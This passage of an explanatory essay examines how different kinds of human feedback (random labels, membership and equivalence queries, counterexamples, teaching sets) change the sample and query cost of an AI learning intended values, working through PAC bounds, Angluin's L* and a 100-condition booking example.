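# How much richer kinds of human feedback can reduce what an AI needs to learn intended values

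## Learning values from a teacher, and how the cost is counted

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence they supply, so that programmers don't have to specify its aims in advance. A person can label outcomes as good or bad, answer the system's questions, correct its guesses, demonstrate the task, pick the better of two answers, or explain in a sentence what went wrong. These kinds of feedback differ greatly in how much effort they take and how much information they give the system. Researchers in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing a learner needs, have measured many of these differences since the 1980s. Most of their results concern logical formulas, grammars and geometric shapes, so applying them to human values takes some care.

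In this theory, a learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of candidate rules, or reward functions, that it considers possible. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much people want them. The teacher, which in value learning is a person or a group of people, supplies feedback. The target is the one member of the class that describes what the teacher wants. The learner uses the feedback to narrow the class until only the target, or something close enough to it, remains.

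The best-known practical version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape large language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two parts: fitting a reward function to people's judgements, and then adjusting the model to produce answers that the function scores highly. Usually, a person compares two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt and picks one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the person picks y with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)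 describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A single comparison shows which answer someone preferred, but not why, or whether either answer was any good.

Suppose an AI can check 100 candidate conditions for any outcome. If the outcomes are travel bookings, one condition might be that the fare is refundable and another that the flight lands before 9 p.m. An outcome is acceptable only if three particular conditions all hold, but the AI doesn't know which ones they are or, at first, how many there are. Real values are far messier, but in this example we can calculate exactly or almost exactly how much feedback of each kind the AI needs.

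### From Gold to Valiant

Researchers knew that the kind of feedback matters before they had a theory of how much feedback a learner needs. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on language learnability (abstract reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) treats learning as repeated guessing. The learner guesses an unknown language after each new piece of information, and succeeds if from some point on the guesses are all the same and all correct. Gold compared two sources of information: a "text", which lists strings that belong to the language, and an "informant", which also identifies strings that do not. A learner with an informant can identify any language in the large context-sensitive family, but a learner with only a text cannot do this even for the regular languages, a far simpler family that machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

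Shafer (2021), in the Berkeley lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, traces this failure to over-generalisation. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the learner has settled on the even numbers. Every further example will be a multiple of 6 and therefore even, so no example will show the learner that its guess is too broad. Similarly, an AI that sees only outcomes people approve of may settle on a rule that is too permissive and never see evidence against it.

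Gold's criterion also sets no deadline, so a learner may guess wrongly a billion times and still count as successful. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) relaxed the accuracy requirement by allowing the final rule to be slightly wrong, but required the learner to find it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The learner could draw typical positive examples at random and could also ask an "oracle" about cases. In a real system, the oracle might be a human expert.

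The limits on what the teacher may do had to be chosen carefully. A teacher free to pick any sequence of examples could use one example to mean 0 and another to mean 1, and spell out the whole answer in code, which amounts to programming the learner. But if the teacher never gives a typical positive example, the learner may have to search through exponentially many cases to find a single acceptable one. Most feedback in value learning falls between these extremes, with plain language close to the first.

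### What random labels cost

Valiant's criterion is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives m random cases with the teacher's labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that disagrees with the target on no more than a share ε of cases from the same source. Here ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample leads to a larger one. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain that both allowances are unavoidable with random examples, because a sample may repeat one case over and over, and even a representative sample misses some fine detail. The number of examples a learner needs to meet this standard is its sample complexity.

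If the hypothesis class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, then this many cases are enough:

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) give a short proof in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. A rule is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with the teacher on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with the teacher on all m cases is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. Any learner that outputs a rule from H fitting all the labels therefore succeeds, no matter which such rule it picks.

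In the example, any subset of the 100 conditions might be the required one, so the number of candidate rules, |H|, is 2^100 and ln|H| is about 69.3. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,230 random labelled cases. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 70 cases, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Halving the tolerated error, ε, doubles the number of cases required.

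The figure of 7,230 is a guarantee for any distribution of cases, and an easy distribution needs far fewer. Suppose each condition holds in half of all cases, independently of the others. The learner can start with a list of all 100 conditions and remove any that an acceptable outcome fails to meet, which is the simplest case of an algorithm that Valiant proved correct. Each acceptable outcome removes about half of the irrelevant conditions still on the list. Eleven acceptable outcomes remove all 97 irrelevant conditions about 95% of the time. Since one outcome in eight is acceptable, finding eleven takes about 88 random cases on average.

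In an unfavorable distribution, something important happens rarely. Blumer and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that, for some distributions, no learner can meet the same standard in this example with fewer than about 297 cases. This is because, when an informative kind of case has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, there is about a 5% chance that 297 draws never include it.

Rare cases are also where PAC learning fits human values least well. A learner can satisfy the guarantee while ignoring one of the three conditions, provided that the condition decides the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases, even if that condition is the one that prevents a disaster. The guarantee also covers only cases from the source that supplied the examples. An AI that searches for high-scoring outcomes will produce a different mix of cases, perhaps one in which the neglected condition always fails.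 Valiant's striking-out method never accepts an outcome that the target rejects, so it errs only by refusing outcomes the teacher would have allowed. That safety comes from the method and the simple form of the rules, and the general PAC guarantee does not include it.

Counting rules stops working when the class is infinite, as it is when a reward function can give its features any real-numbered weights. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a measure that can be used instead, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Blumer and colleagues illustrate it with intervals on a line. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so the dimension is 2. The class of rules that each require some of the 100 conditions has VC dimension 100.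 Given 100 outcomes that each fail a different single condition, a rule can reject any chosen set of them, and accept the rest, by requiring exactly the conditions that the chosen outcomes fail. The class of rules that accept an outcome when a weighted sum of 100 features passes a threshold has VC dimension 101, although it contains infinitely many rules.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases and technical exceptions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension. Researchers are still extending this theory to other kinds of feedback. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines an analogous "alignment dimension" for pairwise preferences and proves that if this dimension is infinite, a class of reward functions is not learnable from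 such preferences under the paper's definition of learnability.

### Four things that feedback might save

Better feedback might reduce the number of examples, the number of questions, the computing time or the human effort, but reducing one often doesn't reduce the others. Sample complexity is the number of examples. Query complexity is the number of questions the learner asks the teacher, such as whether a case the learner made up is acceptable. Computational complexity is the computing time that learning takes, regardless of how much data is available.

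A learner can have enough examples to identify a rule but no feasible way to compute it. Blumer and colleagues showed that learning in polynomial time requires both a VC dimension that grows only polynomially and a fast procedure for finding a rule that fits the data. Valiant used cryptography to argue that the second can be missing. If a cipher is secure against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted, then no feasible procedure can learn to imitate it, even though the cipher has a short description and is easy to run. The short description keeps the number of candidate rules manageable, so a modest sample would contain enough information, but the learner could not feasibly extract it. If human values had similar hidden structure, more labels would not help, but feedback that exposed the structure might.

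With 100 conditions, computing time is a problem only if the learner uses an inefficient method. Crossing conditions off a list takes fewer than a million checks for 7,230 cases. If the learner instead listed every surviving rule, it would have to store about 10^30 of them, and Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls such an explicit list infeasible for most domains.

Human effort is the resource that matters most in practice and the one that theory measures least. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that even simple comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect at scale and at high quality. At one minute per label, 7,230 labels take about 120 hours, or three working weeks. If a written explanation takes ten minutes, it saves time only if it replaces more than ten labels. Most theorems count a click or a paragraph as one reply, so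 reducing the number of replies is only a first step towards showing that people will have less work.

### Counting replies and counting bits

One limit applies to every kind of feedback. Suppose each reply can take one of A values. After n replies there are at most A^n different records of what the teacher has said, and a learner that bases its final rule on that record can arrive at no more than A^n different rules. To be sure of finding the exact target, whichever member of the class it is, the learner needs A^n to be at least |H|. Hence:

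n ≥ log|H| / log A

The bound holds even if the learner chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. With base-2 logarithms, log|H| is the number of bits needed to identify one rule. A yes/no answer or a choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so identifying one rule among 2^100 takes at least 100 yes/no answers.

If the learner knows from the start that exactly three of the 100 conditions matter, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. Identifying the right one takes 17.3 bits, so the minimum falls to 18 yes/no answers. For labels on randomly drawn cases, the finite-class bound drops from about 7,230 cases to about 1,500.

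| Form of each reply | Possible values, A | Minimum replies, any subset possible | Minimum replies, three conditions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 100 | 18 |
| The name of one condition | 100 | 16 | 3 |
| Twelve words from a 1,000-word vocabulary | 10^36 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the table's rows shows that richer replies reduce the number of times the teacher has to respond, but not the 17.3 bits the teacher must supply. Comparing its columns shows that knowing there are three conditions reduces the bits themselves. These figures are minimums, and the counting argument doesn't guarantee that a learner can reach them, since the learner may have no way to ask questions that split the remaining rules evenly. A learner that needs only an approximate rule can sometimes manage with less.

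Richer feedback could narrow the gap between 7,230 random labels and 100 bits. Each label could carry a full bit, but most random labels carry much less. If an outcome fails fifty conditions and the learner is told only that it is unacceptable, the learner can conclude only that at least one of the fifty matters.

All of these figures also assume that the target is a plain list of required conditions. If the target could be any rule at all, there would be a separate rule for each way of labelling the 2^100 possible outcomes, and identifying the right one would take 2^100 yes/no answers. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as agents trying to reach agreement by exchanging messages, and finds a similar difficulty, since the work needed can grow exponentially with the number of tasks on which they must agree. A learner of values has to start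 with some restriction on what values can look like, and that restriction may account for much of the saving that people credit to feedback.

### What the bounds take for granted

The finite-class bound assumes that the target is in the hypothesis class. This assumption fails if someone's real rule is "conditions 3 and 17, or else condition 40", which no list of required conditions can express, or if the rule depends on a 101st condition that nobody thought to include. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a fallback, agnostic learning, which guarantees only that the learned rule's error rate will be within ε of that of the best rule in the class. This guarantee is weak if the best available rule is wrong in a fifth of cases. Agnostic learning can also require more examples. The more robust bounds that Blumer and colleagues discuss for such situations grow with 1/ε², while the simpler ones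 grow with 1/ε, a difference of about a hundredfold at ε = 0.01.

The bounds also assume that the teacher knows the target. Valiant's oracle does, but people often have to work out what they think when a case comes up. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a channel with two stages. A person's values first turn into a judgement, losing detail on the way, and the judgement then turns into something observable, such as a rating. The paper proves that if the channel's capacity is fixed, error has a lower limit that more data alone cannot remove. For example, if a teacher's judgements never register one of the three conditions, collecting more labels gives the learner no more information about it.

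Finally, the answers have to be correct. In the striking-out method, a single wrong "acceptable" can delete a condition that matters, and the method has no way to restore it. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies feedback that is systematically misleading on a fixed share of cases, where the learner's difficulty is identifying those cases.

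## Questions and counterexamples, from 1987

Most labels on randomly chosen cases teach a learner little, because the learner could often have predicted them. In two papers from 1987 and 1988, Dana Angluin worked out what a learner gains by choosing its own questions. The later paper, *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares six kinds of question under a stricter standard than Valiant's. The learner must identify the target exactly, even if the teacher always gives the least helpful truthful answer.

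### Six kinds of question

In a membership query, the learner asks the teacher about a single case. In the other five types of query, the learner asks about a whole rule, and the teacher answers yes or no, giving a counterexample if the answer is no.

| Query | What the learner asks | What the teacher supplies with a no |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this outcome acceptable? | Nothing more |
| Equivalence | Does this rule accept exactly the acceptable outcomes? | An outcome that the rule gets wrong, in either direction |
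| Subset | Is everything that this rule accepts acceptable? | An unacceptable outcome that the rule accepts |
| Superset | Does this rule accept everything acceptable? | An acceptable outcome that the rule rejects |
| Disjointness | Is everything that this rule accepts unacceptable? | An acceptable outcome that the rule accepts |
| Exhaustiveness | Is everything that this rule rejects acceptable? | An unacceptable outcome that the rule rejects |

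An AI acting on someone's behalf can use a subset query to find harm that the rule would allow, and a superset query to find good options that the rule would leave out.

The type of question can greatly change how many questions a learner needs. Suppose the target is a single string of n zeros and ones, like a password, and each candidate rule accepts one string and rejects all others. An obstructive teacher can leave the password undecided for as long as possible. If the learner asks whether string x is acceptable, the teacher says no. If the learner proposes the rule "only x" as an equivalence or subset query, the teacher says no and gives x itself as the counterexample. If the learner makes a disjointness query about x, the teacher says yes. Each reply rules out one string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2^n − 1 questions, or 1,048,575 for a 20-bit password. A learner who can make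 a superset query needs only one. In everyday terms, that query asks "What did you want that I didn't offer?" instead of "Is this what you wanted?" If the learner proposes a wrong string, the teacher has to name an acceptable string that the rule left out, and the password is the only one.

No kind of question helps with every class. Angluin describes a class of N rules, called a "double sunflower", for which a learner who can ask all six kinds still needs N − 1 questions. Each rule accepts one case that all the others reject and rejects one case that all the others accept. All the rules also accept one shared case and reject another. The teacher can answer any question truthfully while ruling out at most one rule.

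Passwords are easy to learn in the PAC sense, though. The number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to n, because a rule naming the wrong password is wrong about just two strings. If the real password hardly ever comes up, the learner can miss it and still meet the PAC standard. Exact learning does not allow this, so it is the better model for a rare condition that prevents a disaster.

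### Majority vote

The obstructive teacher can do this partly because the learner must propose rules from its own hypothesis class. Angluin shows that without this restriction, a learner starting with N candidates needs at most about log₂ N counterexamples. The learner tracks the candidates that fit everything so far and proposes a rule that accepts a case whenever more than half of them do. Any counterexample is a case the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. For passwords, the majority rule is "reject everything", and the only possible counterexample is the password.

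In the example with 100 conditions, suppose the learner knows that exactly three matter. That leaves 161,700 candidate rules, and the first majority vote among them accepts any outcome that meets at least 80 of the 100 conditions. No candidate rule has this form, but the guess is useful because a counterexample to it rules out at least half of the candidates. The learner needs at most 17 counterexamples to identify the target.

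The majority vote is usually hard to compute because the learner can't list every surviving candidate. Angluin found a shortcut for lists of required conditions. If any subset of the remaining conditions might be the target, at least half of the candidates reject an outcome that fails even one of those conditions. The learner can therefore follow the majority by requiring every condition still on the list, as Valiant's striking-out method does.

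A majority vote among sensible rules can also produce nonsense. Suppose three rankings of restaurants remain: a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so the majority's preferences are circular. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) note that a user would reject this output as a hallucination.

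Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, found a way to keep every proposal coherent. The learner proposes a complete ranking of n items, and the user points out one pair in the wrong order. The method divides an n-dimensional cube into regions of equal volume, one for each possible ranking, and proposes the ranking at the center of gravity of the regions not yet ruled out. Whichever pair the user picks, a truthful correction removes at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the remaining volume. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, and about 90 corrections are enough to find the right one.

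Requiring the learner to propose coherent rankings adds rounds when users make mistakes. Alon and colleagues show that if up to k corrections are false, the number of rounds needed to rank n items grows in proportion to n log n + nk. A learner free to propose circular rankings would need only about n log n + k. When d features determine the ranking, as they do for a reward function that adds up weighted features, the number of rounds with coherent rankings grows no faster than d² log n + dk, so adding more items makes little difference.

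### What the three conditions cost

With equivalence queries alone, the learner can use the striking-out method, proposing its current list each time. Until the list is right, it is too strict, so every counterexample is an acceptable outcome that the list rejects. Each counterexample lets the learner strike out at least one of the 97 irrelevant conditions, so it needs at most 97 before it proposes the right rule. An unhelpful teacher can force all 97 by choosing outcomes that each fail only one condition.

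Membership queries are cheaper here because the learner can design its own cases:

1. The learner asks about an outcome that fails all 100 conditions. The teacher rejects it, so at least one condition matters.
2. It asks about an outcome that fails conditions 1 to 50 and meets the rest. A rejection means that a required condition lies in the first half, and an acceptance means that none does. Seven questions of this kind find the lowest-numbered required condition, because 2^7 is 128, more than enough to cover 100 places.
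3. It asks about an outcome that meets only the condition it has found. The teacher rejects this too, so the learner searches again, keeping the found condition satisfied in every later case.
4. After the third search, the teacher accepts an outcome that meets only the three conditions found, and the learner stops.

Three searches of seven questions each, plus four checks, take at most 25 questions. If the learner knows in advance that there are three conditions, it can skip the checks and use 21, close to the minimum of 18 given by counting. The earlier minimum of 100 yes/no answers, for a learner that considers any subset possible, applies to the hardest target in the class. This search uses about eight questions per required condition, so it needs few here because the list of required conditions is short.

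At one minute per answer, 25 questions take 25 minutes, compared with about 120 hours for the 7,230 random labels in the PAC guarantee. The result is also exact and doesn't depend on how common each kind of case is. However, the questions involve strange cases, such as a flight booking designed to fail fifty conditions, which may be impossible or so odd that nobody has a settled view of it. Angluin raised a similar problem with X-rays of possible tumors, where the system may be unable to generate a realistic image with only the features the question requires.

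With both questions and counterexamples, a learner can learn richer rules, such as "conditions 3 and 17, or else condition 40", which the simpler learner described earlier could not. Angluin gives an efficient method for rules made of several alternative lists of conditions, as long as meeting an extra condition never makes an outcome worse. The learner starts by rejecting everything and receives an acceptable outcome as a counterexample. It then drops the conditions that this outcome meets, one at a time, asking whether the result is still acceptable and restoring any condition that is needed. The remaining conditions form one of the alternative lists, which the learner adds to its rule before asking for another counterexample. With two lists and 100 conditions, this takes at most three equivalence queries and 200 membership queries.

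The counterexamples are essential. Angluin proves that if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only yes or no, some rules of this kind require exponentially many questions, even if the learner can also make membership queries. The learner can use membership queries to find out which parts of an acceptable outcome matter, but it may have no way to find a second kind of acceptable outcome by itself.

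### Learning rules about sequences

Many things people care about, such as asking before spending money, depend on the order of events. A finite automaton can represent simple rules of this kind. It reads a sequence one step at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on its final state. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, learns any such automaton from membership and equivalence queries.

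Suppose an AI assistant has two actions, asking for permission (a) and paying (p). Before each payment, the assistant must have asked at least once since the previous payment, or since the start if this is the first. A machine with three states can enforce this rule: one for "no permission", one for "permission granted", and one for "rule broken", which it never leaves. The assistant doesn't know the rule or the number of states.

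The version of L\* in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, keeps a list of sequences that seem to lead to different states and a list of endings that tell those states apart. Here is a complete run:

1. The learner asks about doing nothing, about a, and about p. The teacher accepts the first two and rejects p. So paying must lead to a new state, while asking seems to change nothing.
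2. It asks about pa and pp, and the teacher rejects both. Once the assistant has paid, things seem to stay bad.
3. It now has a complete two-state guess, which accepts every sequence without a payment. The teacher supplies the counterexample ap: asking and then paying is fine.
4. The guess treated the state after asking as the same as the starting state. But a payment is acceptable after asking and unacceptable at the start, so these must be different states. The learner adds a to its list of states and "then pay" to its list of endings.
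5. Five more questions, about aa, aap, app, pap and ppp, fill in the rest. The second guess is correct.

| State reached by | Acceptable now? | Acceptable if a payment follows? | State after asking | State after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Yes | No | a | p |
| a | Yes | Yes | a | Doing nothing |
| p | No | No | p | p |

The run used ten membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, for m states, k actions and counterexamples of at most n steps, L\* needs at most m equivalence queries and m log₂ n + m²(1 + k) membership queries. For example, a ten-state rule over five actions, with counterexamples of up to 32 steps, needs at most ten equivalence queries and 650 membership queries. The method works because each counterexample reveals at least one new state, and the number of states is finite.

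Neither kind of query is enough alone. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept exactly one sequence of n steps, so a learner with only membership queries faces the password problem again. A learner with only equivalence queries finds out that it misjudged a sequence, but it can't ask about parts of that sequence to locate the error. L\* locates the error by binary search, so a counterexample of 1,000 steps requires only about ten extra questions.

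The teacher can express preferences instead of giving absolute verdicts. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries with preference queries and discusses adaptations to reward machines, which are automata whose rewards depend on what has happened so far.

Language models can use counterexamples too, though less reliably. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) had models infer regular expressions, formulas that describe the same rules as finite automata. After each guess, a program returned strings on which the guess and the target differed. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose from 3.2% with standard prompting to 38.1% in one collection, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The gains didn't come from the counterexamples alone, since the system also made the model review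 its earlier reasoning and repair faulty guesses. The repairs were necessary because models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples they had already been given.

### Random tests in place of a yes

In the regular-expression experiment, a program could check a guess against the target perfectly. Angluin doubted that a human expert could do the same, and suggested having the teacher label random cases one by one to test the guess. If the guess gets a case wrong, that case serves as the counterexample. If it gets enough of them right, the learner accepts the guess.

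As with any random sample, a bad rule may pass by luck. A learner that tests many guesses has many chances to be fooled, so each new guess must pass a longer test. The following number of cases for the i-th guess keeps the total risk below δ:

q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

If the learner is allowed 1% error, with a 5% risk of exceeding it, the first guess must get 369 cases right in a row, and each later guess must get about 69 more than the one before. The learner gives up exactness and certainty, and the PAC guarantee it gets instead is weak on rare errors. To have a 95% chance of catching a mistake that appears once in 10,000 cases, the teacher must check about 30,000 cases.

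Engineers use L\* and its successors this way to work out how existing devices behave. *Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) reproduces pages from a 2017 review by Frits Vaandrager that describe several examples. One team used between 855 and 1,696 queries per bank card to learn models with four to eight states. Another used a Lego robot to press the keys of an internet-banking card reader, and the learned model revealed a security flaw. Vaandrager notes that no finite number of tests can prove such a model correct unless the engineers can put a limit on the device's number of states. People, unlike these devices, also get tired and change their minds. At a minute per answer, a person would have needed about 14 to 28 hours to answer the queries for each bank card.

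### What questions do for computing time

L\* also shows that questions can reduce computing time, not just the number of examples needed. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that learning automata from random examples alone is at least as hard as breaking widely used cryptography.

Kearns and Valiant treat a codebreaker as a learner, as Valiant did in his argument about ciphers. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires a secret key. A codebreaker can produce as many training examples as needed by choosing numbers, encrypting them, and pairing each encrypted number with the last bit of the original. Anyone with the key can compute that bit with a small circuit, so the target rule is simple. But a program that learned to predict the bit even slightly better than chance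 could be used to decrypt entire messages. Kearns and Valiant convert these circuits into logical formulas and then, using earlier work by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth, into finite automata. A polynomial-time method for learning automata from random examples would therefore break the RSA cryptosystem, even if the method expressed what it learned as something other than an automaton.

Membership queries avoid this barrier because they let L\* get the label of any sequence. The codebreaker can encrypt chosen numbers but can't get the label of an arbitrary encrypted number, because that would amount to having the key holder decrypt it. Equivalence queries alone don't avoid the barrier, because random tests can replace them. A fast learner that needed only equivalence queries could therefore also learn from random examples, and so break RSA.

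These results all depend on the cryptography being hard to break. The proof based on RSA assumes that the work of breaking it grows faster than any polynomial in the key length. An attack on keys of one particular length wouldn't contradict that assumption, but a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers would. Peter Shor found such a method for quantum computers in 1994, so the RSA result doesn't apply to a learner with a large, reliable quantum computer. The hardness of learning general circuits rests on a weaker assumption. Kearns and Valiant cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and colleagues that requires only the existence of some one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

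Questions also help with learning DNF formulas, which accept a case if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists, such as "refundable and direct, or cheap and not overnight." Feldman (2007) called learning these formulas from random examples a long-standing challenge, even when every combination of conditions is equally likely. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) showed in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* how to use membership queries to predict verdicts slightly better than chance in polynomial time, again when all combinations are equally likely. Jeffrey Jackson then combined many such weak predictors into an accurate one. Jackson's original algorithm was too slow for all but fairly small problems, and real cases are rarely spread so evenly.

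Some classes remain hard to learn even when the learner can ask questions. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995) proved this for general logical formulas under the same cryptographic assumptions as Kearns and Valiant. It also proved this for combinations of many automata, even though L\* can learn each automaton separately. If each person in a group has a simple rule about sequences of actions, an AI learning the group's values can learn every rule efficiently by questioning people one at a time, but the problem may be intractable if it hears only whether a sequence satisfies everyone.

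### How much depends on the counterexample

The worst-case results assume a teacher who picks the least useful counterexample. In the running example, that teacher can make the striking-out learner need 97 corrections. The most helpful teacher needs only one counterexample, an outcome that meets the three required conditions and fails the other 97. If each condition holds in half of all cases and the teacher picks counterexamples at random, the learner needs about seven on average.

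Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, proved that randomness helps this much in general. When a learner must propose rules from a class of N candidates, an obstructive teacher can force it to make a number of proposals proportional to N. If the counterexamples are instead drawn at random from a known distribution, the expected number of proposals is at most log₂ N. For example, when the target rule accepts only a password, a wrong guess disagrees with the target on just two strings, the guess and the true password. If the teacher picks one of them at random, each counterexample has an even chance of revealing the password, so the learner needs two counterexamples on average, however long the password is.

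Bhatia (2018), in *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples*, gives a simpler method with a slightly weaker bound. The learner proposes the remaining candidate rule that agrees most often with the candidates' majority vote. Where this rule and the target disagree, the target is on the minority side at least half of the time, and a counterexample there eliminates at least half of the candidates. Each round therefore eliminates at least a quarter of the candidates on average. For the 161,700 possible sets of three conditions, the method needs at most 42 counterexamples on average, compared with 17 for Angluin and Dohrn's method.

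Users don't pick their complaints at random, so Braverman and colleagues studied a broader family of teachers, which they call symmetric. A symmetric teacher chooses a counterexample based on the two rules that disagree, regardless of which is the learner's guess and which is the target. A teacher who always gives the simplest case of disagreement is symmetric, and so is one who chooses at random. For any symmetric teacher, the number of rounds needed is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the length of the longest series of yes/no questions where each question may depend on earlier answers and every possible combination of answers fits some rule in the class. It is never more than log₂ N, and for passwords it is 1.

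The proof relies on a symmetry between the learner's guess and the target. On any case where two rules disagree, at most one of them can agree with a strict majority of the surviving candidates. If the learner picks its guess at random, in the right proportions, there is at least an even chance that the counterexample eliminates half of the candidates. The same argument works if the surviving candidates are measured by their Littlestone dimension instead of their number. The guarantee requires a finite class. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that for an infinite class, there may be no single limit on the expected number of questions that holds for every target, even with random counterexamples. A limit does exist if the target is also drawn at random from a known distribution.

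Another result in the same 2026 paper is closer to how people use chatbots, since users often flag an answer as wrong without giving a better one. With only two possible answers, the missing correction makes no difference, because rejecting one answer implies the other. With k possible answers, Braverman and colleagues prove that some classes require on the order of k log k times as many rounds per unit of Littlestone dimension. When a system could have given thousands of answers, a thumbs-down gives it far less information than a correction.

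In *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021) study a teacher who picks the most helpful counterexamples possible. They define a measure of how many counterexamples this teacher needs and relate it to the size of a teaching set, which is a set of labelled examples that only the target fits.

### Could a person answer an equivalence query about values?

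A person might be able to say whether a short, readable rule looks right, such as "refundable, lands before 9 p.m., under $400". But a correct yes means that the rule has no exceptions, even in situations the person has never imagined. People are often better at recognizing a bad outcome than at finding the mistakes in a rule. They also can't check a neural reward model this way, because they can't read its billions of weights as a rule.

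Deploying a system can replace asking people whether it is correct. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a developer releases a system, users complain, and the developer updates it. Silence from users counts as a yes, but it only means that they found the system good enough, which the model's definition of acceptance allows for. Each counterexample is also a mistake that the system has already made, which may be tolerable for restaurant recommendations but not when the error can't be undone.

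Users also see only some of the system's mistakes. They notice a bad booking that it made, but usually not a good one that it rejected. This breaks the symmetry that the 2026 results rely on. In the password example, it brings back the worst case, because each complaint rules out only one wrong guess without revealing the right one. The striking-out learner has the opposite problem, because it starts out too strict and can improve only by hearing about acceptable outcomes that it refused, which users usually don't see. A developer could address this by showing users a sample of rejected options, which would work as a rough superset query.

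Subset queries in plain words may suit people better than either full rules or artificial cases. In the running example, the learner could ask, "If conditions 51 to 100 all hold, would you accept the booking whatever else is true?" instead of showing the odd booking that fails conditions 1 to 50. The answer gives the same information, so the learner still needs at most 25 questions. Angluin suggested that questions in a higher-level language might be more practical when realistic cases are hard to construct. But the person has to think of the exception without seeing it. Someone who forgets about late arrivals will say yes, and the search will then rule out a condition that matters.

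## Examples chosen by a helpful teacher, from 1991

A teacher who knows the target rule can choose examples that identify it, instead of only answering questions or waiting for mistakes. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano (1991), and independently Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, worked out how few examples this takes. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that only the target fits. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

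In the running example, with three required conditions out of 100, the teacher needs four examples:

1. An acceptable outcome meets only the three required conditions, which shows that none of the other 97 is necessary.
2. Three unacceptable outcomes each fail one of the required conditions and meet the other 99, which shows that each of the three is necessary.

No smaller set works, because a rule with a fourth condition would still fit without the acceptable outcome, and dropping any unacceptable outcome would allow a rule that leaves out the condition it fails. A rule with r required conditions needs r + 1 examples, up to a maximum of 100, so the teaching dimension of this class is 100, the same as its VC dimension. If the learner already knows that exactly three conditions matter, the acceptable outcome alone is enough, because any other set of three includes a condition that this outcome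 fails.

Four examples are fewer than 25 membership queries or 7,230 random labels. This is consistent with the counting limit, because choosing one outcome among 2^100 can convey 100 bits. The acceptable outcome reveals the rule because it meets exactly the required conditions, so a teacher who can construct it could have listed the conditions instead.

Most people would pick examples from cases they have seen. Suppose a teacher has a record of 400 random bookings, and each condition holds in half of them, independently of the others. About 50 of the bookings will be acceptable. Four of these, chosen well, are usually enough to show that none of the 97 irrelevant conditions matters, because each of the 97 fails in at least one of the four. Three unacceptable bookings, each failing a different one of the three required conditions and meeting the other two, show that those conditions do matter.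 The learner needs only these seven ordinary examples, but the teacher may have to look through 400 bookings to find them, and teaching dimension doesn't count that work.

### A simple class with a rule that is hard to teach

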